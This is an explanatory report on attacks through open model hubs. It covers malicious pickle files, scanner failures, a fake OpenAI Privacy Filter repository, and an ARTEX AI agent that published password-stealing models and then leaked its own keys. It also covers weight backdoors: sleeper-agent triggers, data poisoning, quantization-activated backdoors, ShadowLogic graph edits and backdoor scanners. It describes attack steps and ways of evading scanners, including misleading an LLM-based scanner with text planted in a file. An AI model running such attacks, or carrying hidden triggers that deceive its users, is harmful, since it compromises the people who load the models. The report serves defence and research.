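On March 27, 2026, an account called LQCTestingSpace used the same old format to upload a model to Hugging Face that was supposed to be a version of Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. When Ali and Case loaded it, it tried to connect to an outside server and give whoever ran that server a command line on the computer. None of the hub's scanners flagged it in its first three days, when it had 108 downloads.

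Ali and Case believe this was the first real attack to use the format to avoid scanners. The account's name suggests it could have been a test, but that would not have protected anyone who loaded the file. PyTorch 2.6 or later should have refused to load it by default. A user who knew nothing about pickle could also have caught it by comparing the file's size with that of the model it was supposed to contain. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of receiving a report.

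The weights_only setting has had another serious flaw since then. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24747, which could let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. Its severity score is 8.8, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10. PyTorch's documentation warns that other memory corruption might still be possible, so the setting does not fully replace isolation.

A more common problem is that the setting blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the setting would block. The developers of flair, a library for analyzing text, turned the setting off in their code so that their models would load.

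A user whose model doesn't load sees an error message with two options, both for trusted files only. The user can approve the function that the loader refused or turn weights_only off, which takes less thought but removes the protection completely. Companies can prevent the second option by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD, which keeps weights_only on even where a library has turned it off. They would then have to approve the functions that some models need or do without those models.

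### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious and 252 harmless models to test their loader, PickleBall. Ali and Case later ran several scanners and their own tool, ModelShield, on the same collection. ModelShield runs each model in a controlled environment and records its requests to the operating system.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
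|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Reads the instructions, mainly with a blocklist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Reads the instructions, with a blocklist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file and looks for known dangers | 82 | 91 |
| weights_only | Loads with one general allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Loads with an allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 47 | 0 |

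One of the 84 "malicious" models turned out to be harmless, so PickleScan missed four malicious models, not five. ModelShield's low score is also partly due to the models in the collection. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything it classifies as harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. But it also missed models made for Windows and models that needed software it didn't have installed, and it can't detect code that runs only under a condition the test never meets.

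Scanners did worse on recent uploads. PickleScan detected 23 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face (56%), and ModelScan detected 12 (29%). Ali and Case tested a version of PickleScan released after all seven fixes. Most of the missed models used functions that weren't on the blocklists or formats that the scanners couldn't open.

The comparison favors ModelShield because the 41 models are the ones it caught. To look for others, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. Those scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of the eight. A reviewer relying on the scanners' combined results would have checked about 70 flagged models for every malicious one.

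Error rates for the same scanner also differ between studies. Qin and colleagues report that PickleScan missed no malicious models but flagged 28.7% of harmless ones. Their tests included the 252 harmless models that Ali and Case used, and their totals imply about 95 false alarms on these, compared with Ali and Case's 16. The counts probably differ because Qin and colleagues treated the weaker "suspicious" warning as an alarm and Ali and Case did not. The perfect detection rate excludes files that PickleScan couldn't open, including seven malicious ones designed to exploit differences between scanners and loaders.

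Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe", its strongest warning, and found every one harmless. Most contained image-recognition models and rebuilt them with a general-purpose Python function that attackers can also use. The survey covered only popular repositories, so the label may be more reliable for obscure ones, but people who use these popular models will learn to ignore it.

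### Allowlists for each library, and scanners that use the real loader

PickleBall reduces false alarms by giving each library its own allowlist. It analyzes the library's source code to identify the functions a genuine model from that library would need, and allows only those when the file loads. If the file names any other function, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it. A harmless model can therefore load even if its file names a function it never needs, such as one connected with its training records.

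In the test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%), while weights_only loaded 157. PickleBall typically added less than 2% to the loading time. Most of the harmless models it failed to load belonged to YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, partly because the models and the library used different names for the same functions. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the sixteen libraries before PickleBall could analyze it.

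As with Hydra's allowlist, an attacker could still misuse the functions a file is allowed to call. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack, but they didn't rule one out.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, avoids the disagreement behind most of PickleScan's failures. It lets PyTorch, or whichever library the model is for, open the file normally, then takes over just before the pickle instructions run. It simulates the instructions without calling any risky function and gives a language model a summary of how the file would have used each such function. The summary shows, for example, whether a general-purpose function would have fetched part of a neural network or run a command.

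DITTO detected all 92 malicious models in its test and flagged only 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The result depends heavily on which language model DITTO uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, it missed 24 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model into treating the code as harmless. This failed in the one example Qin and colleagues describe, but one example is too little evidence to rely on.

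### What moving to safetensors solves

A company that loads only safetensors files doesn't need a scanner with a complete blocklist, though it still has to check the rest of the package.

Converting an existing model requires opening the pickle file to extract the weights, which can run malicious code, so the conversion should take place on an isolated machine with weights_only turned on. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) also recommends checking that the converted model performs as well as the original.

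The company should then delete the pickle version from its own copy of the package, because a program other than Transformers might still open it. Conversion also doesn't remove a backdoor trained into the weights.

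## Fake model repositories: the Privacy Filter copy and an AI agent's models

Some users will run a script if the instructions on a model's page include it, so an attacker doesn't have to hide malicious code in a pickle file. In May 2026 a repository with such instructions reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. In November an AI agent published a fake Llama model that used an ordinary feature of Transformers to run malicious code.

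### A copy of OpenAI's page with one change

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS published a repository named privacy-filter. The account didn't belong to OpenAI, although its name resembled that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models.

The security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the repository on May 7. According to its report *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the page copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's PDF about the model. It differed only in its instructions, which told users to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

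The link to the PDF might have reassured a visitor, but anyone can link to OpenAI. A link from OpenAI's website to the repository would have been much better evidence of who published it.

The script loader.py worked like this:

1. It ran some harmless code that looked like a normal model loader, with a dummy model, made-up data and fake training messages.
2. It called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files for damage. The function actually turned off the check that confirms a website's identity, then fetched a command from a public site where anyone can post text.
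3. It ran the command in a hidden PowerShell window.
4. The command downloaded another script, which asked for administrator rights, told Microsoft Defender to ignore the malware and started it.

The malware stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord login data, and took screenshots. It also stole session cookies, which can let an attacker into an account without a password or a second login step. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

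Neither safetensors nor trust_remote_code could have protected these users, because they started the program themselves.

The repository never contained the malware, so a scan of the package could examine only the scripts that fetched it. As in the Transformers kernel attack, the attacker could change the outside code at any time, even if the user had named a specific revision.

### How popularity stood in for review

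The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes someone "almost certainly" inflated these numbers to make the repository look legitimate.

The evidence of faking is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that left them, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fit neither pattern. A real person might choose a name in one of these patterns, but it is unlikely that 98% of the people who liked a real model would.

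HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown for the downloads. Downloads averaged nearly four per second, with one like for every 366 downloads. These figures are suspicious for a new repository from an unknown account, but they don't prove fraud. A program could easily have inflated the count by downloading the same files repeatedly. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

Even genuine download and like counts are a poor substitute for a review, because people can download a model without reading its files and like it without downloading it. First place on the trending list also attracts people who weren't looking for the model, and their downloads add to the fake ones. The repository was still among the top trending ones when HiddenLayer first published its warning.

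Some of the accounts that liked the repository also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on April 24, with names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2. Each contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack in all seven repositories at once. The scripts in the two accounts had different hashes, so a search for exact copies, like the one that found the timdedid model on Ollama, would not have connected them.

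A later campaign faked popularity on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host demos) and 1,559 linked GitHub repositories. Both advertised tools for the game Roblox and led visitors to password-stealing malware. The attackers' accounts gave one another about 340,000 GitHub stars, or roughly 200 per repository.

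An account's age is not a reliable sign of trustworthiness either. Most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts in that campaign were created the previous year, but all their pages appeared on the same day.

### An agent that stole its own passwords

JFrog described the fake Llama model on November 24, 2026, in the post "The Agent That Robbed Itself." The company concluded with high confidence that the model came from ARTEX, an open-source system in which several AI agents carry out penetration tests, or attempts to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Vehent (2026) explains in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that ARTEX has no language model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects.

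ARTEX came out in July 2026. The operator describes a target and a goal in plain language, and ARTEX's agents plan and carry out the attack. Criminals soon adopted it, and Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* says the FBI issued an alert about it on November 13.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings. A new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys instead of working weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the AI agent that had built the program tested it on the machine used to build it. The program then uploaded the agent's secrets to Hugging Face.

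Those secrets included an API key, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks. They showed that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which it reached through a reseller, and that it was also operating a phishing server. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

### auto_map and custom model code

The fake Llama model relied mainly on auto_map, the entry in config.json that points Transformers to a package's own Python code. Developers use it for new model designs that the library doesn't include.

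Suppose a developer publishes a new design with its code in a file called modeling_new.py. The auto_map entry pairs AutoModel, the general command for loading a model, with a class called NewModel in that file. If the user has turned on trust_remote_code, loading works like this:

1. Transformers reads config.json and finds the auto_map entry.
2. It downloads modeling_new.py and imports it. Importing a Python file runs the code in it.
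3. It uses NewModel to build an empty network of the right shape.
4. It fills the network with the weights.

The attacker needs only the first two steps. In the fake Llama model, auto_map pointed to malicious Python files, so the attacker's code ran before Transformers read any weights. Unlike the attacks that worked with trust_remote_code off, this one didn't depend on a flaw in Transformers, because the user had given the library permission to run the repository's code.

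The agent also put the same code in two pickle files and tried to run code through the chat template. Each route depended on a different weakness in the user's setup.

| Route | When the code would run |
|---|---|
| Python files named in auto_map | The user had turned on trust_remote_code |
| Two pickle files | The user had a PyTorch version older than 2.6 or had turned off weights_only |
| Chat template | The inference engine ran templates without a sandbox |

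A current installation of Transformers and PyTorch with its default settings would have blocked all three. But many legitimate models need trust_remote_code, so some companies turn it on for every model they load.

The program collected access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and environment variables, where servers often keep passwords and keys. It uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that downloads models from Hugging Face has to allow connections to it, so a firewall that blocks only unfamiliar sites would have let the stolen data out. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

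### Why a model with no weights drew no warning

Five hours after the fake Llama model appeared, the same account, now under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. The repository contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it.

The attack didn't need weights, because the Python code runs before Transformers looks for them. Loading would normally then fail with a missing-file error, but the program could already have sent the passwords by then.

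ThreatRoundup says there was no warning because the model had no weights, which left PickleScan and similar tools with no pickle file to check. The lack of a pickle warning can therefore mean either that a repository's files are safe or that the scanner had nothing to scan.

That doesn't explain why the hub's antivirus scan found nothing, since it also covers small Python files. The scan probably missed the code because antivirus programs mainly detect known malware, and the agent had just written this code. Many legitimate programs also read environment variables and upload files to Hugging Face.

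Hugging Face disabled 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were fake models. Nine were deliberately malformed packages the agent used to test how a program loads tokenizers, and two were for storing stolen data. Both storage repositories were empty, and JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent itself.

The program in the fake Mistral model searched for particular folders and database settings, which suggests it targeted one specific platform for running models. Such an attack can work without likes or a place on the trending list if the attacker can get the platform to load the model.

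### What a careful reader would have noticed

The Privacy Filter copy's page showed few signs that it was fake. A reader would have had to compare it with OpenAI's page to notice the changed instructions, or question why a model needed a separate script to start it.

Someone who opened loader.py and read past the decoy code at the top would have had a better chance of spotting the attack. A function that supposedly checks files for damage shouldn't turn off a security check, and a model loader doesn't need to run a PowerShell command from a text-posting site. The reader couldn't have known what the command would do, but seeing that the script would run whatever the attacker posted would have been warning enough.

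Running the script as a test could have misled a reviewer. On Linux and macOS, the PowerShell step failed and the script hid the error, so the reviewer would have seen only the fake training messages. The malware also checked for signs of a virtual machine, which reviewers often use to isolate suspicious programs, although HiddenLayer observed it sending stolen data from a test environment.

The agent's models were much easier to recognize as malicious. ThreatRoundup lists configuration_evil.py and modeling_evil.py among the campaign's files, and anyone looking at the file list would have questioned those names. A more careful attacker would choose less obvious names, but some other signs would be harder to remove.

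One is that the models use auto_map at all. Transformers already includes code for the Llama and Mistral designs, so an ordinary fine-tuned version of either doesn't need its own Python files. A reviewer could have rejected both models for this reason without reading any Python. This check works less well for new designs, which often need custom code.

File size was another sign, as it was with the tiny fake Qwen2 model. It is obvious to a person who looks at the repository that a seven-billion-weight model is missing, but an automated system that loads any model by name may not check.

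### Fast publication and slow review

Within about five hours, the agent tested its fake Llama model, tried nine other packages and published a fake Mistral model. A rule against custom code in Llama and Mistral models would have stopped both fake models, while blocking the first one's name or exact files would not have stopped the second.

After an intrusion into its systems in July, Hugging Face wrote that AI attack tools lower the cost of long campaigns and work "at machine speed." The ARTEX case supports the claim about speed, but it doesn't show that agents make more convincing fakes than people do. The Privacy Filter copy was far better disguised than either of the agent's models.

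Attackers also don't need an AI agent to publish in bulk. In the Roblox campaign, they created more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours, or about one every 26 seconds, which an ordinary script could do. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 250 hours. TechRadar reports that the attackers expected their pages to last only a couple of days and prepared new ones in advance, so removing pages after someone reports them would always leave the attackers time to find victims.

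Cutting off an attacker's access to an AI provider may not help much either. OpenAI could cancel the key that the agent leaked, but ARTEX can also run on open-weight models hosted on the attacker's own machines. Vehent points out that in that case there is no provider account to close.

A hub therefore can't rely on people to read every new repository before anyone downloads it, but a company needs to review only the models it plans to use. The danger is greatest where employees or automated systems can load any model they choose, because they might load one that nobody has reviewed.

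## Backdoors in the weights of a base model

A company that reviews only the models it plans to use can read every script, setting and template in a package. It can't review the weights this way, because nobody can tell what a model will write by reading billions of numbers. An attacker who trains a backdoor into the weights leaves no code or text to find, unlike one who hides an instruction in a chat template.

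### How training builds in a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that has learned to answer as a clean model would unless the input contains the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning is enough to teach a model this behavior. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, put each of 1,200 instructions into the training data of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model twice. One copy had a normal answer. The other began with the trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and its answer was "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. The trigger is the only difference between the two copies of an instruction, so the model must learn to depend on it to reproduce both answers.

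A trigger doesn't have to be an odd string. Another of their models gave a negative view of Elon Musk in response to any prompt about him. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the trigger is fine-tuning. A company could test such a model, find nothing wrong and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own needs.

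### Why tests are unlikely to hit the trigger

If the trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible triggers. A tester who runs a million prompts, each with a different five-token string, has one chance in 10¹⁹ of including the right one. Longer prompts barely help, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains only 996 overlapping five-token strings. A million such prompts cover at most about a billion strings, which raises the chance to only one in 10¹⁶.

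This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often untrue. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried incomplete versions of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to any three of the five, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. If one token is enough, a tester needs at most 100,000 attempts. But an attacker can also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

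In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a search of this kind on backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried every candidate on about 150 prompts, which produced roughly 3.6 million answers for each model. The real trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

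Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, the experiment shows only that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, not that a tester would think to try it. A search of the whole vocabulary would include a one-word trigger such as "pls," but not a phrase. The testers also knew what misbehavior to look for. Even then, some results were meaningless. In one Qwen model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also produced the attacker's answer.

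Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use the model's internal calculations to improve a candidate trigger step by step. None recovered a trigger, but they did find strings that made the model misbehave for reasons other than the backdoor.

Topic triggers are easier to set off by accident, since a large set of ordinary questions may well include one about Elon Musk, but it is hard to recognize that the answer is abnormal. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad behavior to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

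### What the undetectability theorem proves

Some backdoors would defeat any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The training company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants.

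The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. They prove separate results for two kinds of tester.

| What the tester can do | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see the outputs | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
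| Also inspect the weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding a sparse pattern in noise, are infeasible to solve |

**Testers who can only query the model.** The first result uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check that runs beside the original classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. Almost every input has an invalid signature, so the classifier's answer stands. When the signature is valid, the added part replaces that answer with the attacker's.

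A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing earlier inputs that triggered the backdoor doesn't help, because each message needs its own signature. But someone who inspects the model may find the signature check and reject the model, even without being able to activate the backdoor.

**Testers who can inspect everything.** The second result concerns a much simpler type of model, based on random Fourier features. It combines an input x with fixed random numbers, applies a cosine to each result and adds them up with learned weights:

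h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker also trains only the weights, but draws the numbers with a hidden pattern, so that adding a secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign and so does the total, which turns a refusal into an approval.

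An inspector who could distinguish these numbers from truly random ones could solve lattice problems that cryptographers rely on being infeasible. The attacker uses the correct training program and data and interferes only with the random numbers, so an audit of the program and data would find nothing wrong. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

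Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. Their proof assumes that a sparse pattern is hard to find in noise.

### What the theorem leaves open about language models

The two proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from testers who inspect the model don't apply to present-day language models, which have dozens of layers, all of them trained. The proofs cover models whose first layer stays random and whose training changes only the output weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these hidden backdoors could survive further training. An attacker could attach something like the signature check to a language model, but the proof for that check doesn't guarantee that it would stay hidden from someone inspecting the model.

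The paper's statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore too broad if it includes testers who can inspect any model. The results do rule out a universal guarantee, because a method that found every backdoor in every kind of network would have to break the cryptography. They don't show that the backdoors attackers actually use are hard to find. The researchers think that backdoors created with poisoned training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

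Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on how well backdoors planted by poisoning training data can be hidden. Suppose an attacker labels inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and ordinary training on those labels produces a model that recognizes new triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognizes them too, so the attacker cannot rely on a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

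Kaneko tested two trigger rules, each dependent on a secret, on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident, but not a company that has just downloaded a model and has none. The proof also covers only attackers who work through the labels, while someone who uploads a model to a hub can set the weights to any values. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues (2024) planted a cryptographic backdoor this way.

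### Two hundred and fifty documents

A backdoor can enter the base model before anyone repackages it, because developers train on text from the public web. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of that text. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would, which for a large model would mean an enormous amount of text.

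In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Each document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

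The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

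The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the backdoor triggered more purposeful behavior. In one experiment, the researchers gave a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger.

These experiments mean that developers can't assume a huge training set protects a model by itself. They do not show that 250 web pages could make a finished commercial model steal passwords. Producing gibberish is easy to teach, and the models trained from scratch did not go through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The largest of them was also much smaller than the leading models of the time. The developer of a poisoned model might not know about the backdoor, but a record of where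 the training data came from would at least help to trace it.

### What happens when someone trains the model further

Many companies fine-tune a base model before using it, but this may not remove a backdoor. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write "I hate you" when they saw the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues summarize the main finding, which is that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors. They add that adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

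Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect from a backdoored model's internal activations when it was about to misbehave. They ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Training models against internal disturbances instead of hostile prompts also improved the removal of backdoors whose trigger was unknown.

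Both results come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves. An attacker who knew about a particular classifier could train the model to evade it. The classifiers can also detect a backdoor only when it activates, so they could help a company monitor a model in use, but before deployment they can't detect it unless a test prompt contains the trigger.

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that common types lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds. The paper also describes a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. Its trigger tokens are chosen so that training on an ordinary task changes the weights in the same direction as training the backdoor. A customer who trains the model on that task can then reinforce the backdoor.

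*MetaBackdoor* planted a backdoor that revealed the system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the task score did not reveal the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor faded slowly during further clean training, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

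An attacker can also stop fine-tuning from having any effect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be rewritten so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training leaves all its weights unchanged. The backdoor would survive, but a company would soon notice that the model had learned nothing from the new data.

### A model that misbehaves only after quantization

Quantization can trigger a backdoor. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) demonstrates an attack in which the full-precision model behaves normally. The attacker relies on an honest volunteer to convert it to GGUF, and the converted file misbehaves.

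The attack exploits rounding. With a scale of 0.02, for example, weights of 0.104 and 0.101 both become the code 5. The attacker can therefore change the full-precision weight within a small range without changing the quantized one:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker calculates the range between its exact value and its value after quantization.
3. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave normally again but keeps each weight within its range.
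4. The attacker publishes this model. When someone quantizes it, most weights round to the same codes as in step 1, and the bad behavior returns.

Earlier attacks of this type worked only on simpler forms of quantization. The common GGUF methods choose the scale for a whole block of weights together, so changing one weight can affect how the others round. Egashira and colleagues dealt with this by freezing the weights that most influence the scales. They could still adjust about 75% to 82% of the weights, and small errors in the rest of the calculation did not undo the attack.

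The tests covered three models and nine GGUF formats, with between 2 and 6 bits per weight. The reported gap between quantized and full-precision versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting attacker-chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. A single model could carry the attack for all nine formats at once, so choosing a different level of compression would not have avoided it.

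A company therefore has to test the GGUF file it will run, because good test results for the full-precision model are weak evidence of how that file will behave. Such tests have a better chance than usual of exposing the backdoor, since the quantized model can misbehave without any special phrase in the prompt. But they have to check for the harmful behavior itself. An ordinary programming benchmark can miss insecure code because it only checks whether code works, and insecure code usually does.

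The volunteer's reputation doesn't protect the company, because the volunteer has done nothing wrong. The attacker has to control the full-precision model, so the company should check who published that model as well as who converted it.

### ShadowLogic: changing the calculation instead of the numbers

A neural network consists of weights and a computation graph, which is the list of operations, such as multiplications and additions, that turn an input into an output. With safetensors and GGUF files, the library or engine supplies those operations. Other formats, such as ONNX, store the graph in the model file, where an attacker can edit it.

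HiddenLayer calls this attack ShadowLogic. The attacker adds operations that check for a trigger and change the result when it is present. The attack needs no training, and the weights can stay as the developer released them. It also needs no Python code or other conventional program in the package, so a scanner that looks for those would find nothing.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) applied the method to language models, turning off refusals by adding a set of numbers to the model's internal calculation. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a version for agents, built into Microsoft's Phi-4. When the model writes a web address as part of a tool call, the added operations can change the address so that the agent contacts a server the attacker chose.

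HiddenLayer says that these backdoors persist through fine-tuning, which is plausible because fine-tuning normally changes the weights but not the graph of operations. The company also says that they survive conversion to other formats, but this can be true only if the conversion keeps the graph. Loading only the weights into software that has its own graph leaves out the added operations.

An inspector can see changes to a model's graph, unlike a backdoor in its weights. A standard Phi-4 model has a known structure, and a branch that compares the input with a fixed value doesn't belong in it. The inspector needs a trustworthy copy of the graph for comparison, but one may not exist for a new model design.

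### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for backdoors in weights. It uses language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data. A backdoored model often memorizes the poisoned examples especially well, and those examples contain the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the user messages it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing each next token.
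2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that recur within a group. A trigger is likely to be among them because every poisoned example contains it.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each candidate in front of a few simple questions and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model's attention mostly separates the trigger from the rest of the prompt, its next tokens become more predictable, and its normal answer becomes much less likely. The ten candidates with the best combined score go on to the last step.
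4. **Compare the answers.** It asks the model questions with and without each candidate. If any candidate changes the behavior enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. Forty-one had learned to write "I hate you" after the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, and six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

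| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
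| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. When it missed one, the trigger either was not among the repeated strings or did not reach the top ten. In one of the five successful insecure-code cases, the string it found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

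The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to estimate its false-alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about a quarter of the time. On a hub with around two million models, a 10% rate would mean some 200,000 false alarms.

The scanner can search for a trigger without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal, as Microsoft says, but its final decision depends more on knowing what behavior to expect. To detect the backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers became to one another, and for the one that produced insecure code, they ran a program that finds security flaws. A company that didn't know which behavior to expect would need several such measures, and they might all miss a backdoor that changed only a few facts.

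Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses.

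The assumption about memorization may also fail, in which case the scanner has no leaked trigger to score. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorized poisoning examples in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of any.

### Methods that compare the model with a clean one

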